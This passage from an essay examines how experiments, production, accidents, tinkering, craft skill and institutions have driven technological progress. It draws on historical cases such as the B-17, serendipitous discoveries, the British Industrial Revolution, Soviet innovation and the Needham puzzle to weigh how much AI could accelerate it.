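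Executives at other bomber makers found that some parts travelled more than a mile between workstations fifty feet apart. A simulation would also have shown this, as would drawing the parts' routes on a map. A little knowledge of anatomy might also have led someone in Europe to fix the old horse harness, which thousands of years of use had failed to do.

Ford tried to solve the problems in advance at Willow Run, a huge plant in Michigan that made the B-24, a bomber about the size of the B-17. Its engineers designed an assembly line with permanent steel dies, special machines and moving conveyors, so that the equipment would determine how people worked. According to Mishina, the plant was very efficient once it was running, but sorting out small technical details took much longer than Ford expected. The war ended before it reached full capacity. Boeing's plant, which was little more than a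 big empty hall with movable jigs and cranes, could start sooner and change as people found problems.

Willow Run is only one factory, and its engineers had no computers. Ford also blamed some of the delay on changes to the bomber's design, which better planning of the factory wouldn't have prevented. A modern simulation would catch many of the clashes and badly fitting parts that held up the line. But, like a simulation of a cell, it can't reveal a cause its makers left out. Boeing's tooling superintendent described a worker who, when a machine broke down, used a hand tool to keep production on schedule and made parts that didn't fit further along the line. A simulation could include that possibility once somebody had thought of it, along with thousands of others that never happen.

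Rare faults are especially hard to find without production. If a fault appears at random in one unit out of a thousand, a factory has to make about 3,000 units to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Engineers can sometimes find it sooner by testing parts under extreme conditions, but those tests are experiments. Once they know about the fault, AI may find the cause in an afternoon.

Other problems depend on what people do with the product. Boeing made 1,549 engineering changes to the three mass-produced versions of the B-17, and requests from the battlefield kept its engineers so busy that they had little time to make the aircraft easier to build. German pilots found that they could attack it from straight ahead, where it had few guns, so the last version had a new gun turret under the nose. A very good analyst might have spotted this weakness in 1941, but would have had to guess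 which of the bomber's many weaknesses the Germans would exploit.

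## Accidents and unexpected findings

Making things can turn up solutions that nobody was looking for, as well as faults. In the 1940s the engineer Percy Spencer was working on a radar set when it melted a chocolate bar in his pocket, and he went on to invent the microwave oven. Such finds are called serendipity, a word the writer Horace Walpole coined in 1754 for discoveries that people make by "accidents and sagacity". In his sense, serendipity takes both luck and somebody who sees what the accident is good for.

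In *Serendipity*, Yaqub (2016) starts with 118 such stories from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, and sorts them by whether the finder was trying to solve a particular problem and by what the finding solved.

| Was there a target? | What the finding solved | Yaqub's name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The intended problem, by an unexpected route | Mertonian | Charles Goodyear had spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat when he let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
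| Yes | A different problem | Walpolian | Pfizer was testing a drug for chest pain when trials showed that it treated impotence; it became Viagra |
| No | A problem people already had | Bushian | Horace Wells saw a man who had taken laughing gas hurt his leg and feel nothing, and began using the gas as an anaesthetic |
| No | A problem that came up later | Stephanian | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask and saw that a film inside held the pieces together; after hearing of injuries in car crashes, he made safety glass |

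The line between accidental and deliberate discovery is blurred. Goodyear found exactly what he was looking for, so Walpole wouldn't have counted his discovery as serendipity, but anyone who saw only the moment at the stove might think he had no target. Researchers who count lucky discoveries classify cases like his in different ways.

### Reasoning towards the unsought

Pek van Andel, who has collected cases of serendipity for years, argues that nobody can get logically from the old to the really new (van Andel, in *Serendipity at Work*). Applied to the causes of progress, the argument has three steps:

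1. Many important findings came to people who weren't looking for them.
2. Nobody can reason their way to something they aren't looking for.
3. Thinking alone would therefore miss those findings, however much of it there was.

The second step is mistaken because a discovery can surprise the person who makes it and still be predictable. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell discovered pulsars, which are spinning neutron stars, when she noticed an odd signal from a radio telescope. Walter Baade and Fritz Zwicky had predicted neutron stars three decades earlier. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found the radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to get rid of noise in their antenna, two decades after George Gamow had predicted it. Yaqub points out that these discoveries count as accidents only because the observers didn't know of the predictions. Astronomers who knew of them could have looked for neutron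 stars and the radiation, although they would still have needed the telescopes.

Some unsought findings don't need a new observation. Smalheiser describes software that searches for one paper showing that A affects B and another showing that B affects C, and then suggests that A may affect C. Don Swanson, who pioneered the method, combined two published findings in the 1980s: fish oil makes blood flow more easily, and people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers go numb in the cold, have unusually thick blood. He suggested treating them with fish oil, and a small trial later found that it helped some of them.

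Other findings could not have been reasoned out in advance. In 1948 the psychiatrist John Cade suspected that uric acid caused mania, and he happened to use it in the form of a lithium salt. His patients improved dramatically because of the lithium. Nothing he knew pointed to lithium, so better reasoning from the same facts would only have shown him that his theory was weak.

The argument from accident therefore holds for some discoveries, but in those cases it mostly repeats the case for experiments, which is that some facts can't be learned without observing the world. It also suggests a risk in planning, because an AI that runs only the experiments it expects to be most informative might avoid the mistakes that produce surprises.

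Many biologists, for example, had exposed bacteria to ultraviolet light and measured how many survived. The careful ones always worked in the same lighting, so they never found out that daylight helps bacteria recover. Albert Kelner and Renato Dulbecco were less tidy and sometimes left their dishes near a window. The physicist Max Delbrück recommended "limited sloppiness" for this reason. Barry Marshall was also lucky when he tried to grow a bacterium from patients' stomachs. His laboratory threw dishes away if nothing had grown after 48 hours. A robot following that rule would have thrown away the dishes that were left in the incubator for five days over Easter. The bacterium grew in those dishes, and it turned out to cause most stomach ulcers.

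An AI could be sloppy on purpose by randomly varying conditions that researchers usually keep fixed and recording each change. A few dozen dishes, half of them in daylight, would probably have revealed the effect of light. But the AI could vary only the conditions it had thought of, and the extra dishes would take laboratory time.

### Counting lucky discoveries

Estimates of how often discoveries involve luck run from about 6% to 50%, largely because researchers count different things.

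For *Using 'Citation Classics' to study the incidence of serendipity in scientific discovery*, Campanario (1996) read 205 commentaries that scientists had written about their own highly cited papers. McCay-Peet and Wells (2017) report that 17 of them, or 8.3%, mentioned chance or luck. This figure omits accidents that scientists left out of their commentaries. Ross, Copeland and Firestein (2024), in *Serendipity in Scientific Research*, cite a 2016 survey of more than 3,000 researchers that put the rate at 17%. They also warn of the opposite bias, since people tell stories about accidents only when they end well.

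The most quoted figure is that half of all patents come from happy accidents. Kennedy (2016), in *How to Cultivate the Art of Serendipity*, a New York Times article, helped to spread it, and outlets such as ScienceAlert repeated it. It comes from a survey of inventors of 9,017 European patents, which Gambardella, Giuri and Mariani (2005) reported in *The Value of European Patents*. The survey asked which scenario best described how the invention came about:

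| Inventor's answer | Share |
|---|---|
| The target of a research project | 38.2% |
| An expected by-product of a research project | 11.6% |
| An unexpected by-product of a research project | 11.6% |
| An idea from a job other than inventing, developed further in a project | 20.2% |
| Inspiration, or an idea from such a job, with no further development | 13.9% |
| Other | 4.6% |

The first two answers add up to about half. Gambardella and colleagues wrote that the remaining half "arises unexpectedly" from research with other purposes or from activities other than inventing. But that half would also include a machine operator who deliberately designs a better feeder because the old one jams. Only the unexpected by-products (11.6%) clearly fit the usual meaning of serendipity.

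Even that figure is unreliable. The share was about 17% in Germany and the Netherlands but 3% in France and Spain, a gap wide enough to suggest that inventors may have understood the question differently. The survey would also have missed Goodyear, because he could truthfully have answered that his invention was the target of his research.

Hargrave-Thomas, Yu and Reynisson (2012), in *Serendipity in anticancer drug discovery*, searched three books and one paper for stories of lucky drug discoveries. They found a lucky event behind 84 of the 1,437 drugs on the market, or 5.8%. Including 263 chemical relatives of those drugs raises the share to 24.1%, or 35.2% among cancer drugs. Whether to include the relatives depends on the question being asked, because chemists usually developed them on purpose but might never have started without the original accident.

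Clinical use or trials showed that 53 of the 84 drugs helped with a condition other than the one they were meant for. Drugs that act on the brain and nerves were the largest group among the 53. Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues attribute this partly to the lack of laboratory tests for mental illness. Luck seems to matter most where theory and tests are poor, so it might matter less if AI improved them.

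In 2014, Bhaven Sampat compared the diseases that grants from the US National Institutes of Health were meant to address with the drugs that followed. Mark McKenna's review in Jotwell reports that nearly half of the drugs could be traced to a grant for a different disease. Among drugs based on the funded researchers' own patents, 23% of those that came from a disease-focused grant were first used for another disease. These figures measure how often research departed from its official purpose, not how often the results surprised the researchers. As McKenna notes, some scientists may have applied to the cancer institute because it had money, while planning all along to study something else.

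These percentages don't measure how much progress depended on luck. In 1856 William Perkin was trying to make the malaria drug quinine when he made a purple dye instead. Paul Ehrlich later found that some dyes stain bacteria selectively, which suggested to him that other chemicals might kill them selectively. Tests of dyes then led to the sulfa drugs, the first widely used antibacterial medicines. In a count of discoveries, Perkin's accident counts the same as one that led nowhere. The count also doesn't measure how much later these advances would have come without his accident.

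### New instruments

*Predictable serendipity* (2026), a study of more than 750 major discoveries, suggests that lucky discoveries would often have been made before long without the luck. It covers all the discoveries that won science Nobel prizes up to 2022, along with others that textbooks treat as landmarks. About one in six involved a reported moment of luck. But these tended to come soon after somebody had created a powerful new tool, and other researchers with the same tool could have made them. An improved microscope revealed cells, for example, and a better spectrograph revealed a planet around another star. On this view, the tool makes a discovery possible, and chance helps determine who makes it and in which year.

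The best reply to the argument from accident is that if many people could have had the same accident, progress didn't depend on any one of them having it. Wilhelm Röntgen, for example, discovered X-rays in 1895 with a glass tube that passed electricity through a near-vacuum, and many laboratories had such tubes. Five years earlier, Arthur Goodspeed in Philadelphia had accidentally taken an X-ray picture with one and put the picture aside as a curiosity.

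Goodspeed's picture also shows that having the tool wasn't enough to make the discovery. According to BBVA OpenMind's *Why Edison Didn't Win a Nobel Prize*, Thomas Edison similarly saw a current cross a vacuum from a hot filament to a wire in 1883, wrote it down and moved on because he saw no use for it. The effect became the basis of the vacuum tube two decades later. Chapter summaries of a book by Krauss, who also wrote the study, give the average gap between a new tool and the discovery it led to as 30 years in the 1800s, 10 years in the late twentieth century and 6 years most recently.

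The gap gives a rough idea of what better thinkers could add. If AI immediately saw everything a new instrument could reveal, discoveries like the recent ones would come about six years sooner. This gain would come only once, because discoveries could then arrive only as fast as new instruments did. The gain could be larger if existing instruments can still reveal much that everybody has missed, because the average gap includes only discoveries that somebody eventually made. AI might also invent instruments faster, though people or robots would have to build them.

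The study has two weaknesses as evidence about technology. First, its sample consists of successes, so it can't show how many powerful new tools led to nothing. Nor does it rule out that ordinary findings might follow new tools just as closely, since scientists adopt new tools all the time. Second, the sample is drawn from science, whereas many accidents behind inventions needed only everyday equipment, such as Goodyear's stove, and most of the lucky drug discoveries came from watching patients.

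### More minds watching

Bell found the first pulsar by reading about 30 metres of chart paper a day. No team of people could read all the data from a modern sky survey that way, and *AI and Citizen Science for Serendipity* (2022) notes that astronomers now need machines to pick out the oddities. People also overlook things in smaller sets of observations. Many scientists had operated on African clawed frogs, but only Michael Zasloff investigated why their wounds rarely got infected, which led him to a new kind of antibiotic in their skin.

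The number of useful accidents is roughly the number of surprising events multiplied by the share that somebody notices and follows up. If that share is now one in ten, perfect observers could raise the number of useful accidents tenfold. Any further increase would require more experiments, production or patients. Nobody knows the true share, because accidents that people overlook rarely leave a record.

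Monitoring more data also produces more false alarms. Suppose one observation in a million shows something new, and a program catches every such observation but also wrongly flags one ordinary observation in a thousand. It would raise about a thousand false alarms for each discovery. AI could dismiss many of them by checking old data or finding a fault in the instrument, but ruling out the rest would require new observations.

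AI should be especially good at connecting an unexpected finding with a problem in another field. Penzias and Wilson understood their noise only after talking to other physicists, and Benedictus saw a use for his flask only after hearing about car crashes. A system that has read the literature of every field wouldn't have to wait for this information. But a million copies of one model may all overlook the same thing, so Trammell's concern that AI systems think too much alike is even more serious here than in ordinary research.

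Human researchers could also notice less as they hand over more of the work to AI. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Cultivating Serendipity and Protecting Night Science* (2026) argues that the frustrations and detours of research sometimes lead to discoveries, and that scientists who rely too much on AI would miss those discoveries. Its evidence is anecdotal. For example, the biologists Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher trace six published papers to confused conversations about gene activity that began without any hypothesis. AI could hold similar conversations, but nobody has shown that they would be as productive.

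### Accidents without a laboratory

People who do no physical work can still discover things by accident. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that had rounded the numbers to three decimal places. He expected the same weather, but the new run soon looked completely different. His mistake helped found the study of chaotic systems. AI systems run far more computations than Lorenz did, so they should have many more chances to make such discoveries.

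However, Lorenz's surprise followed from equations he had put into the computer himself, and stray mould cannot contaminate a simulated dish. For surprises like the mould, an AI without a laboratory would depend on other people's accidents, many of which it could find in records. In 1947 a patient taking a new drug for hives mentioned to her doctor that she no longer felt sick on the ride to his office, and the drug became the travel-sickness remedy Dramamine. An AI that read millions of doctors' notes might catch such a remark within days if the doctor had written it down.

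Many surprises go unrecorded because nobody thinks to look for them. Constantin Fahlberg discovered the sweetener saccharin in 1879 when his food tasted oddly sweet and he went back to taste everything on his workbench. He had made the same compound before by another method, but had no reason to taste it. A robot making saccharin for the first time would have recorded its weight and perhaps its melting point, and analyzing those two numbers could not have shown that it was sweet.

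## Tinkering and craft skill

Many improvements come from tinkering, which is deliberate trial and error by users, craftsmen and engineers outside formal research. For example, a mill worker wedges a loose roller, or a farmer welds a guard onto a plough, and keeps the change because the machine works better. Tinkering overlaps with learning by doing, but a tinkerer may own a single machine and never have built one.

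Tinkerers often rely on tacit knowledge, which is skill that people can't fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi summarized the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. Nobody got one to work from written descriptions alone. The teams that succeeded had been in touch with people who had already built one.

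### Many small improvements

The economist Robin Hanson thinks most progress is the sum of a great many small improvements by people in different places. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (Hanson, 2022), he argues that this is why progress usually looks steady, since even the rare big inventions barely change the total.

Hanson uses this view to argue against a sudden leap by a single AI project. Some forecasters imagine a small team whose AI finds a few deep insights into its own design and, within months, outperforms the rest of the world. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's reply that most economic progress doesn't come from basic research and most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he also thinks intelligence consists of many fairly specialised tools,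 so no single insight would improve them all.

Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites support his claims much less strongly than he suggests. Steady growth is weak evidence too, because even a single great invention raises output smoothly if people take decades to adopt it. John Enos's 1962 study of oil refining provides better support. It found that most of the industry's productivity growth came from later improvements to refining processes rather than the original inventions, as Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2011) note in *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*.

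Hanson expects economic growth to speed up again, as it did with farming and industry. By his estimates, the human economy took about 250,000 years to double before farming, about 1,000 years after it, and about 15 years after industry. He attributes these jumps mainly to better ways of spreading improvements, and thinks the economy might double every few weeks or months after the next one. His argument therefore counts against one AI project getting far ahead of everybody else, but not against very fast progress once firms everywhere use AI.

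### The people who built the machines

The British Industrial Revolution is a good test of how much craft skill matters, because Britain had the better craftsmen and France arguably had the better theorists. Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda (2020) point out in *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* that the best engineering textbook on machinery in 1790 was French. Its chapter on steam engines was better than anything in English, yet British firms led the world in building the engines.

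Watt built his first experimental engine in 1768, but the cylinder fitted badly, and he made little progress until he moved to Birmingham, a centre of metalworking, in 1774. He wrote that the main obstacle to building engines was "always smith-work". Samuel Crompton's spinning mule of 1779 began as a small wooden machine with 20 to 30 spindles. A mechanic named Henry Stones improved it and used iron parts, and within a few years a water-powered mule could drive 400 spindles.

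Steelmaking shows how hard tacit knowledge is to transfer. Around 1740 Benjamin Huntsman, a clockmaker, found a way to make high-quality steel in clay crucibles. His competitors in Sheffield soon copied it, but French steelmakers couldn't get consistent results, although their government spent heavily on the attempt. Coal's chemistry varies greatly, and British furnace workers had learned over generations how to get an even heat from the coal they had. The historian J. R. Harris called such skills "unanalysable pieces of expertise". Even a perfect manual from Sheffield might have misled someone burning different coal.

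Kelly and colleagues tested whether mechanical skill also explains where industry grew. They measured industry in each of England's 41 counties by the share of men who worked in textiles in 1831. Nobody had counted the mechanics of the 1790s, so they used the 1851 census to count male mechanics and toolmakers aged 60 or over by county of birth. Most of these men would have started their apprenticeships in the late 1790s.

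Skill, farm wages in the 1760s and access to markets together explain about 70% of the variation between counties in the share of textile workers. A county with twice the share of mechanics had about four times the share of textile workers, and one with 10% lower wages had nearly twice the share. Literacy, banks and nearby coal explain almost nothing more. Gloucestershire dominated the woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and failed to mechanise, and West Yorkshire took over.

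Skilled men might have followed the new mills rather than attracted them. To check this, Kelly and colleagues used the fees that watchmakers charged apprentices between 1750 and 1780, which tended to be low where there were many skilled masters. The estimated effect of skill rose by about half, though it became much less precise. Skill made no difference to where people made shoes or clothes, trades in which methods were hardly changing. Nor did it make a difference in heavy metalworking, where nearby coal and a long local tradition mattered more.

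*The Last Crusade*, an essay on the published version of the study, doubts that the fees solve the problem, because the number of masters could itself have depended on trade or early textile growth. It also objects that a comparison between English counties can't show why Britain industrialised before France. The historian Nuala Zahedieh thinks demand came first, and that Britain's Atlantic slave economy created the market for mechanical and metalworking skills.

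Even if skill did come first, the study measures where people worked in textiles, not where they invented. It is fairly good evidence that a region needed mechanics to adopt the new machines, but weaker evidence about how much of the improvement in those machines came from mechanics.

### Inventors, tweakers and implementers

Meisenzahl and Mokyr collected information on the careers of 759 British mechanics and engineers and distinguished three kinds of work, though some people did all three. Major inventors made the breakthroughs that appear in textbooks. Tweakers fixed an invention's faults and adapted it to new uses. Implementers built, installed and maintained the machines, which took great skill but not necessarily originality.

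Most of the 759 mechanics had learned their trade as apprentices, and formal education played only a minor role. More than 40% never took out a patent, so patent counts miss many of their improvements. But the sample includes only the best-known mechanics, because tens of thousands of others left too few records to trace.

Meisenzahl and Mokyr don't think these craftsmen could have produced the Industrial Revolution without major inventors. Europe had had sophisticated artisans since the late Middle Ages, and if their small improvements had been enough, the revolution should have come much sooner. Inventors also needed craftsmen. Leonardo da Vinci designed many machines that nobody built in his lifetime. Inventors and craftsmen were complements, and Britain had an unusually large supply of craftsmen.

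Economic historians also disagree about how much the inventors owed to science. Robert Allen studied the backgrounds of the leading inventors and concluded that most had few connections with the scientific culture of the time. If so, theoretical knowledge may have mattered little in the Industrial Revolution. *Connecting the Scientific and Industrial Revolutions* (Kelly and Ó Gráda, 2020) argues that both sides are wrong to treat thinkers and craftsmen as separate groups.

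From the sixteenth century, navigators, gunners and surveyors needed people who could measure angles and calculate with them. "Mathematical practitioners" taught them, wrote textbooks in everyday language and made instruments, and one person often did several of these jobs. They ranged from unknown craftsmen to Galileo. Their work led to ever more accurate scales and adjustment screws, and the accuracy of astronomical measurements improved about 10,000-fold between the sixteenth century and the early nineteenth. Engineers then built the same kinds of screws and scales into machines for cutting metal. Joseph Whitworth, for instance, cut gears for Charles Babbage's unfinished calculating machine before becoming the world's leading maker of metal-cutting machines.

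England also had a third of France's population but at least three times as many instrument makers, or at least nine times as many per person. A textile inventor could therefore benefit from mathematics without meeting a mathematician, by hiring a watchmaker. Allen's evidence about who the inventors knew can't rule this out, but it doesn't follow that science guided what they invented. Mokyr (2021), in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, thinks it is an exaggeration to credit the revolution either to uneducated tinkerers or to Newtonian science.

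### Improvements that people shared

Allen also studied how firms improve things together. In the ironworks of Cleveland, in north-east England, blast furnaces grew from about 50 feet tall to 80 feet or more between the 1850s and the 1870s, and the air that firms blew into them got much hotter. Both changes saved fuel. No firm ran a research programme to find the best height. When one firm built a slightly taller furnace, it told others how well the furnace worked, and the next firm built one a little taller. Allen called this "collective invention". The experiments cost little extra because the firms needed new furnaces anyway.

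The steam engines that pumped water out of Cornish mines improved in a similar way. In 1811 mine managers began publishing a monthly report on how much water each engine lifted per bushel of coal, along with details of its design. Alessandro Nuvolari, who has studied these reports, attributes much of the later progress to this sharing. By the 1840s, when physicists had still not worked out a full theory of heat engines, a typical engine did roughly three times as much work with the same amount of coal.

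Tinkering remains common. Eric von Hippel, an economist who studies innovation by users, and two colleagues surveyed 1,173 British adults in a study published in 2012. About 6% had created or modified a product for their own use in the previous three years, which implies nearly 3 million people nationally. Including the value of their time, these 3 million people spent over 1.4 times as much on this as all British firms spent developing consumer products. These figures measure effort, though, and many of the modifications were probably useful only to the people who made them.

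In earlier work, von Hippel found that users had invented about three quarters of the important improvements to several kinds of scientific instrument. Most of those users were scientists. A scientist who rebuilds a microscope is both a tinkerer and a researcher, so some of what users invent should also count as a contribution of research.

### A wheel that improved without understanding

The Cornish engineers improved their engines before anyone had a good theory, but they must have understood a great deal about them. *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) tests whether people can improve a device without understanding it. Participants moved weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. They worked in chains of five, and each one could see settings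 that the previous person had tried and how fast the wheel had gone.

According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel goes faster when the weights are close to the axle and accelerates more when its centre of mass starts higher up. To test whether participants understood this, Derex and colleagues showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but the later participants did no better on the test.

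In some chains, participants also passed on a written theory of how the wheel worked, but this didn't speed up the improvement. Most people came up with a simple theory about just one of the two causes. Those who inherited such a theory explored fewer possibilities, so a poor explanation can be worse than none.

*Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution* notes that another experiment with the same set-up gave a different answer. François Osiurak and colleagues reported in 2021 that participants' understanding improved along with the wheel. They concluded that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things affect one another, matters for improving technology. Their result doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to understanding, because participants may also have learned how the wheel worked by seeing which settings were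 fast.

The wheel is easy to improve without understanding it, because a run takes seconds and gives a single number. Suppose a machine has three parts with ten possible settings each. If a tinkerer can improve each part separately, 30 trials are enough. But if the machine works only when all three settings are right, there are 1,000 combinations to try, and someone who understands the machine could rule out most of them. Watt's engine had many parts that had to fit and work together, so it was probably much more like the second case.

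Henrich, who explained Tasmania's loss of complex skills by its small population, describes a technique that works even though its users don't know why each step is there. Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains substances that release cyanide. People in the Amazon remove them by scraping, washing, boiling and waiting, which takes days. The poison can take years to do its damage, so a cook who skipped a step might never connect the illness with it. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues, however, that people who don't know why a technique works can't easily adapt it when conditions change. Traders took manioc to Africa without the Amazonian recipe, and people there still suffer from cyanide poisoning centuries later.

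*Innovation in the collective brain* (Muthukrishna and Henrich, 2016) extends this idea to innovation in general. It compares a society to a brain in which people are the neurons. New ideas come from lucky accidents, combinations of existing ideas and small improvements, none of which requires a genius. Innovation is faster when more people are in contact, copy one another more accurately and differ more in what they do.

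### Thinking that nobody counts as research

Someone who believes that thinking drives progress can reply that tinkering, like much of learning by doing, is itself thinking. Crompton experimented with his spinning mule for at least six years. The Cornish engineers compared one another's designs and tried to work out why some did better, though no statistician would have counted their work or Crompton's as research.

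The reply is largely right, and it makes a big difference to the forecast. If research produced only half of past progress and AI can't supply whatever produced the rest, MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario brings about 145 years' worth of progress in a decade instead of 280. Suppose instead that the rest came from tinkerers' thinking, and AI could do that too. If there is now as much tinkering as research, and tinkering has grown by 1% a year and research by 4%, total effort has grown by about 2.5% a year. Since that was enough to keep technology advancing at 1.25% a year, ideas can't have been getting harder to find as fast as the research statistics suggest. In the equation, β falls from 2.4 to 1.5, and the decade brings nearly 400 years' worth of progress. The growth rates are invented, because nobody has measured tinkering over time, but they show that leaving tinkering out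 of the statistics doesn't necessarily make the forecast too high.

Still, AI could replace tinkerers only if it could do their whole job, including the part that isn't thinking. Watt knew in 1768 that he needed a cylinder that fitted. More thought might have led him to a better way of boring one, but somebody would still have had to build and use the boring machine. According to a comment on *The Last Crusade*, a threshing machine needed both great force and delicate action, so it became practical only when workshops could make parts well enough.

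Tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because AI systems learn from examples and a furnace worker wouldn't have to put the skill into words. But the systems would need a record of what the worker saw, heard and felt, and of what happened to the steel. Most crafts have no such record, and people or robots would have to do the work many times to create one.

Tinkerers also know things about their surroundings that no library contains. A loom operator may know that one roller sticks on damp mornings, while an AI in a distant data centre would need a person or a sensor to report it. Firms could supply this information by using AI in every workshop, which would fit Hanson's account of progress better than a single brilliant machine would.

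Trammell warns that AI systems think too much alike, so variety might be what they are worst at providing. Cleveland's ironmasters learned from one another partly because they disagreed about how tall a furnace should be. Copies of one AI model would be in contact and copy each other accurately, as Muthukrishna and Henrich recommend, but they might all choose the same height. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reports that in experiments on how techniques develop, groups whose members are only partly connected can do better than isolated ones. One likely reason for keeping some distance is that people who see everything at once may all copy the first good solution and stop looking for a better one. A company could divide its AI systems into groups, give each group different information, and let them work separately for a while before they compare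 results, but each group would then need its own equipment for experiments, such as a furnace.

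## Institutions and incentives

A Cleveland ironmaster could build a taller furnace without asking permission, and the firm kept the money it saved on fuel. A guild, a ministry or a worried competitor might have stopped the experiment in other times and places. Institutions are the laws, organisations, norms and markets that determine who may try a new method and who gains from it. They reward invention, steer it towards some problems rather than others, and help or hinder the spread of new methods. Each of these effects would enter the idea production function in a different place.

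Rewards act as a multiplier on research effort. If the world's institutions were so bad that nine tenths of research effort achieved nothing, MacAskill and Moorhouse's values for λ and β imply that progress would at first drop to about 18% of its normal pace. But the useful tenth would still grow by 4% a year, so progress would eventually return to its normal pace. Technology would then be at about half the level it would otherwise have reached, or about 58 years behind.

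Steering allocates research effort among fields. Meisenzahl and Mokyr separate the direction of British invention from its rate. High wages and cheap coal may have led inventors to design machines that saved labour and burned coal, but they don't explain why there was so much invention.

Obstacles to new methods limit how much of the known technology people can use. If every invention takes ten years to get past the people who can block it, and technology grows by 1.25% a year, people use technology about 12% below the best available. If technology grows ten times as fast, at 12.5% a year, a decade contains a century of progress at the slower rate, and the same ten-year delay leaves people using less than a third of the best available.

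### Soviet scientists

The Soviet Union is the usual test of whether talent achieves much without good institutions. By the late 1980s it officially had about 1.5 million "scientific workers", while the United States had fewer than a million scientists and engineers in research. The Soviet figure includes many university teachers who did little research, but the country did have real talent. Soviet engineers launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961, and built weapons that rivalled America's. Two Soviet physicists shared the 1964 Nobel prize for work that led to the laser.

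The Hungarian economist János Kornai listed the major civilian innovations since 1917 and found that almost none came from socialist economies. In *Innovation and Dynamism* he concludes that socialism could at most develop new military products. One of his examples is Marcell Jánosi, a Hungarian engineer who built a small floppy disk in a hard case in 1974. The state's managers declined to mass-produce it, and Jánosi had no other company to take it to.

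Soviet factory managers had good reasons to avoid new methods. They earned bonuses for meeting output targets, and installing a new machine meant stopping production. If the machine worked, the planners would raise next year's target. No new firm could enter the market and take the factory's customers. Weapons makers had a more demanding customer, because the armed forces could compare their work with American weapons and reject it if it was poor.

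Kornai's list has other possible explanations. Russia was much poorer than the United States long before 1917, and firms tend to launch new consumer products where people can afford them. The Soviet government also assigned a large share of its best scientists to weapons research, and Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. The United States spent heavily on military research too, but American companies could use the results to make civilian products. One company developed the microwave oven after a radar engineer noticed that his chocolate had melted.

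Germany offers a closer comparison, since East and West had been one country until 1945. East Germany made the Trabant 601 car from 1964 to 1990 with few changes, while West German car makers replaced one model after another. But institutions weren't the only difference. Soviet occupiers had shipped away much of East Germany's industrial equipment, and about three million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall was built.

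The slowdown in Soviet growth is weaker evidence than the missing products. William Easterly and Stanley Fischer found in 1995 that the slowdown could have happened without any slowdown in TFP growth. The country kept adding machines faster than workers, and if machines were a poor substitute for workers, each extra machine would have added less output than the last. But Easterly and Fischer also found that Soviet growth from 1960 to 1989 was the worst in the world after accounting for investment and education.

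Soviet talent produced a great deal where the state wanted results and could judge them, but very little where success depended on thousands of managers choosing to try something new. The Soviet record therefore supports only a narrower version of the claim that talent yields little without institutions. AI researchers wouldn't need a bonus to invent a better machine, but managers might still need one to install it.

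### Why China did not turn to experiment

China is a much older case of talent producing new technology more slowly than before. By the fourteenth century, the Chinese had invented gunpowder, the compass, paper and printing. In the late eleventh century, they made about 150,000 tons of iron a year, five or six times as much per person as Europeans. The question of why they then fell behind is named after Joseph Needham, a historian of Chinese science. In *The Needham Puzzle*, Lin (1995) offers an answer that combines population, experiment and careers.

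Lin treats each attempt to improve a technique as a random draw. In premodern times, most draws came from farmers and artisans as they worked, perhaps one each per season. China had about twice as many people as Europe until about 1300, so it had more draws and found more improvements.

This advantage fades as technology improves. If every draw comes from the same distribution, the thousandth has only one chance in a thousand of beating all the earlier ones. A thousand draws produce about 7.5 improvements on average, and a million produce about 14. To keep improving at a good pace, people need better materials or better science, which raise the quality of the draws. Europeans began to get more and better draws after the scientific revolution of the seventeenth century. An experimenter could make as many trials in a year as thousands of farmers made in their lifetimes, and scientific theory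 increasingly suggested which trials to make.

The record of Chinese farm tools fits this account. Of 68 major implements that appeared between 221 BC and modern times, 35 date from 961 to 1279 and only four from 1369 to 1644. The historian Mark Elvin and others attribute the slowdown to population growth, which they think made labour so cheap that nobody needed labour-saving tools. Lin replies that the population had fallen by the late fourteenth century, leaving about 50% more farmland per person than three hundred years earlier. If cheap labour had caused the slowdown, labour-saving inventions should have become more common again, but they didn't.

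Lin blames the civil service examinations for China's failure to develop experimental science. Government service was the most honoured career, and entering it required memorising Confucian classics containing 431,286 characters. This took six years at 200 characters a day, and candidates then had to study commentaries several times as long. An ambitious young man had little reason to study mathematics or learn to run experiments, and once in office he had little time for either.

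Needham thought that China's bureaucracy had held back merchants and their values. Wen-yuan Qian, another historian, blamed a state strong enough to impose a single ideology. Lin thinks both exaggerate. From 1451 rich merchants could buy offices and even degrees, and the unorthodox philosophy of Wang Yangming spread through hundreds of private academies although the court banned it three times. Europe in Galileo's time wasn't very tolerant either.

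But Lin has no figures on how many potential scientists the examinations diverted. China already had the examinations during its most inventive centuries, and European universities also sent many of their ablest students into theology and law. Lin's model implies that the examinations may have done little harm while artisans invented from experience, and held back progress only once it needed people with scientific training. This is plausible but hard to test with only two cases, China and Europe. China's history still fits poorly with Kremer's view that more people bring faster progress, because Europe overtook China even though China's population was several times larger in 1800 than in 1400.

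### Changing one rule

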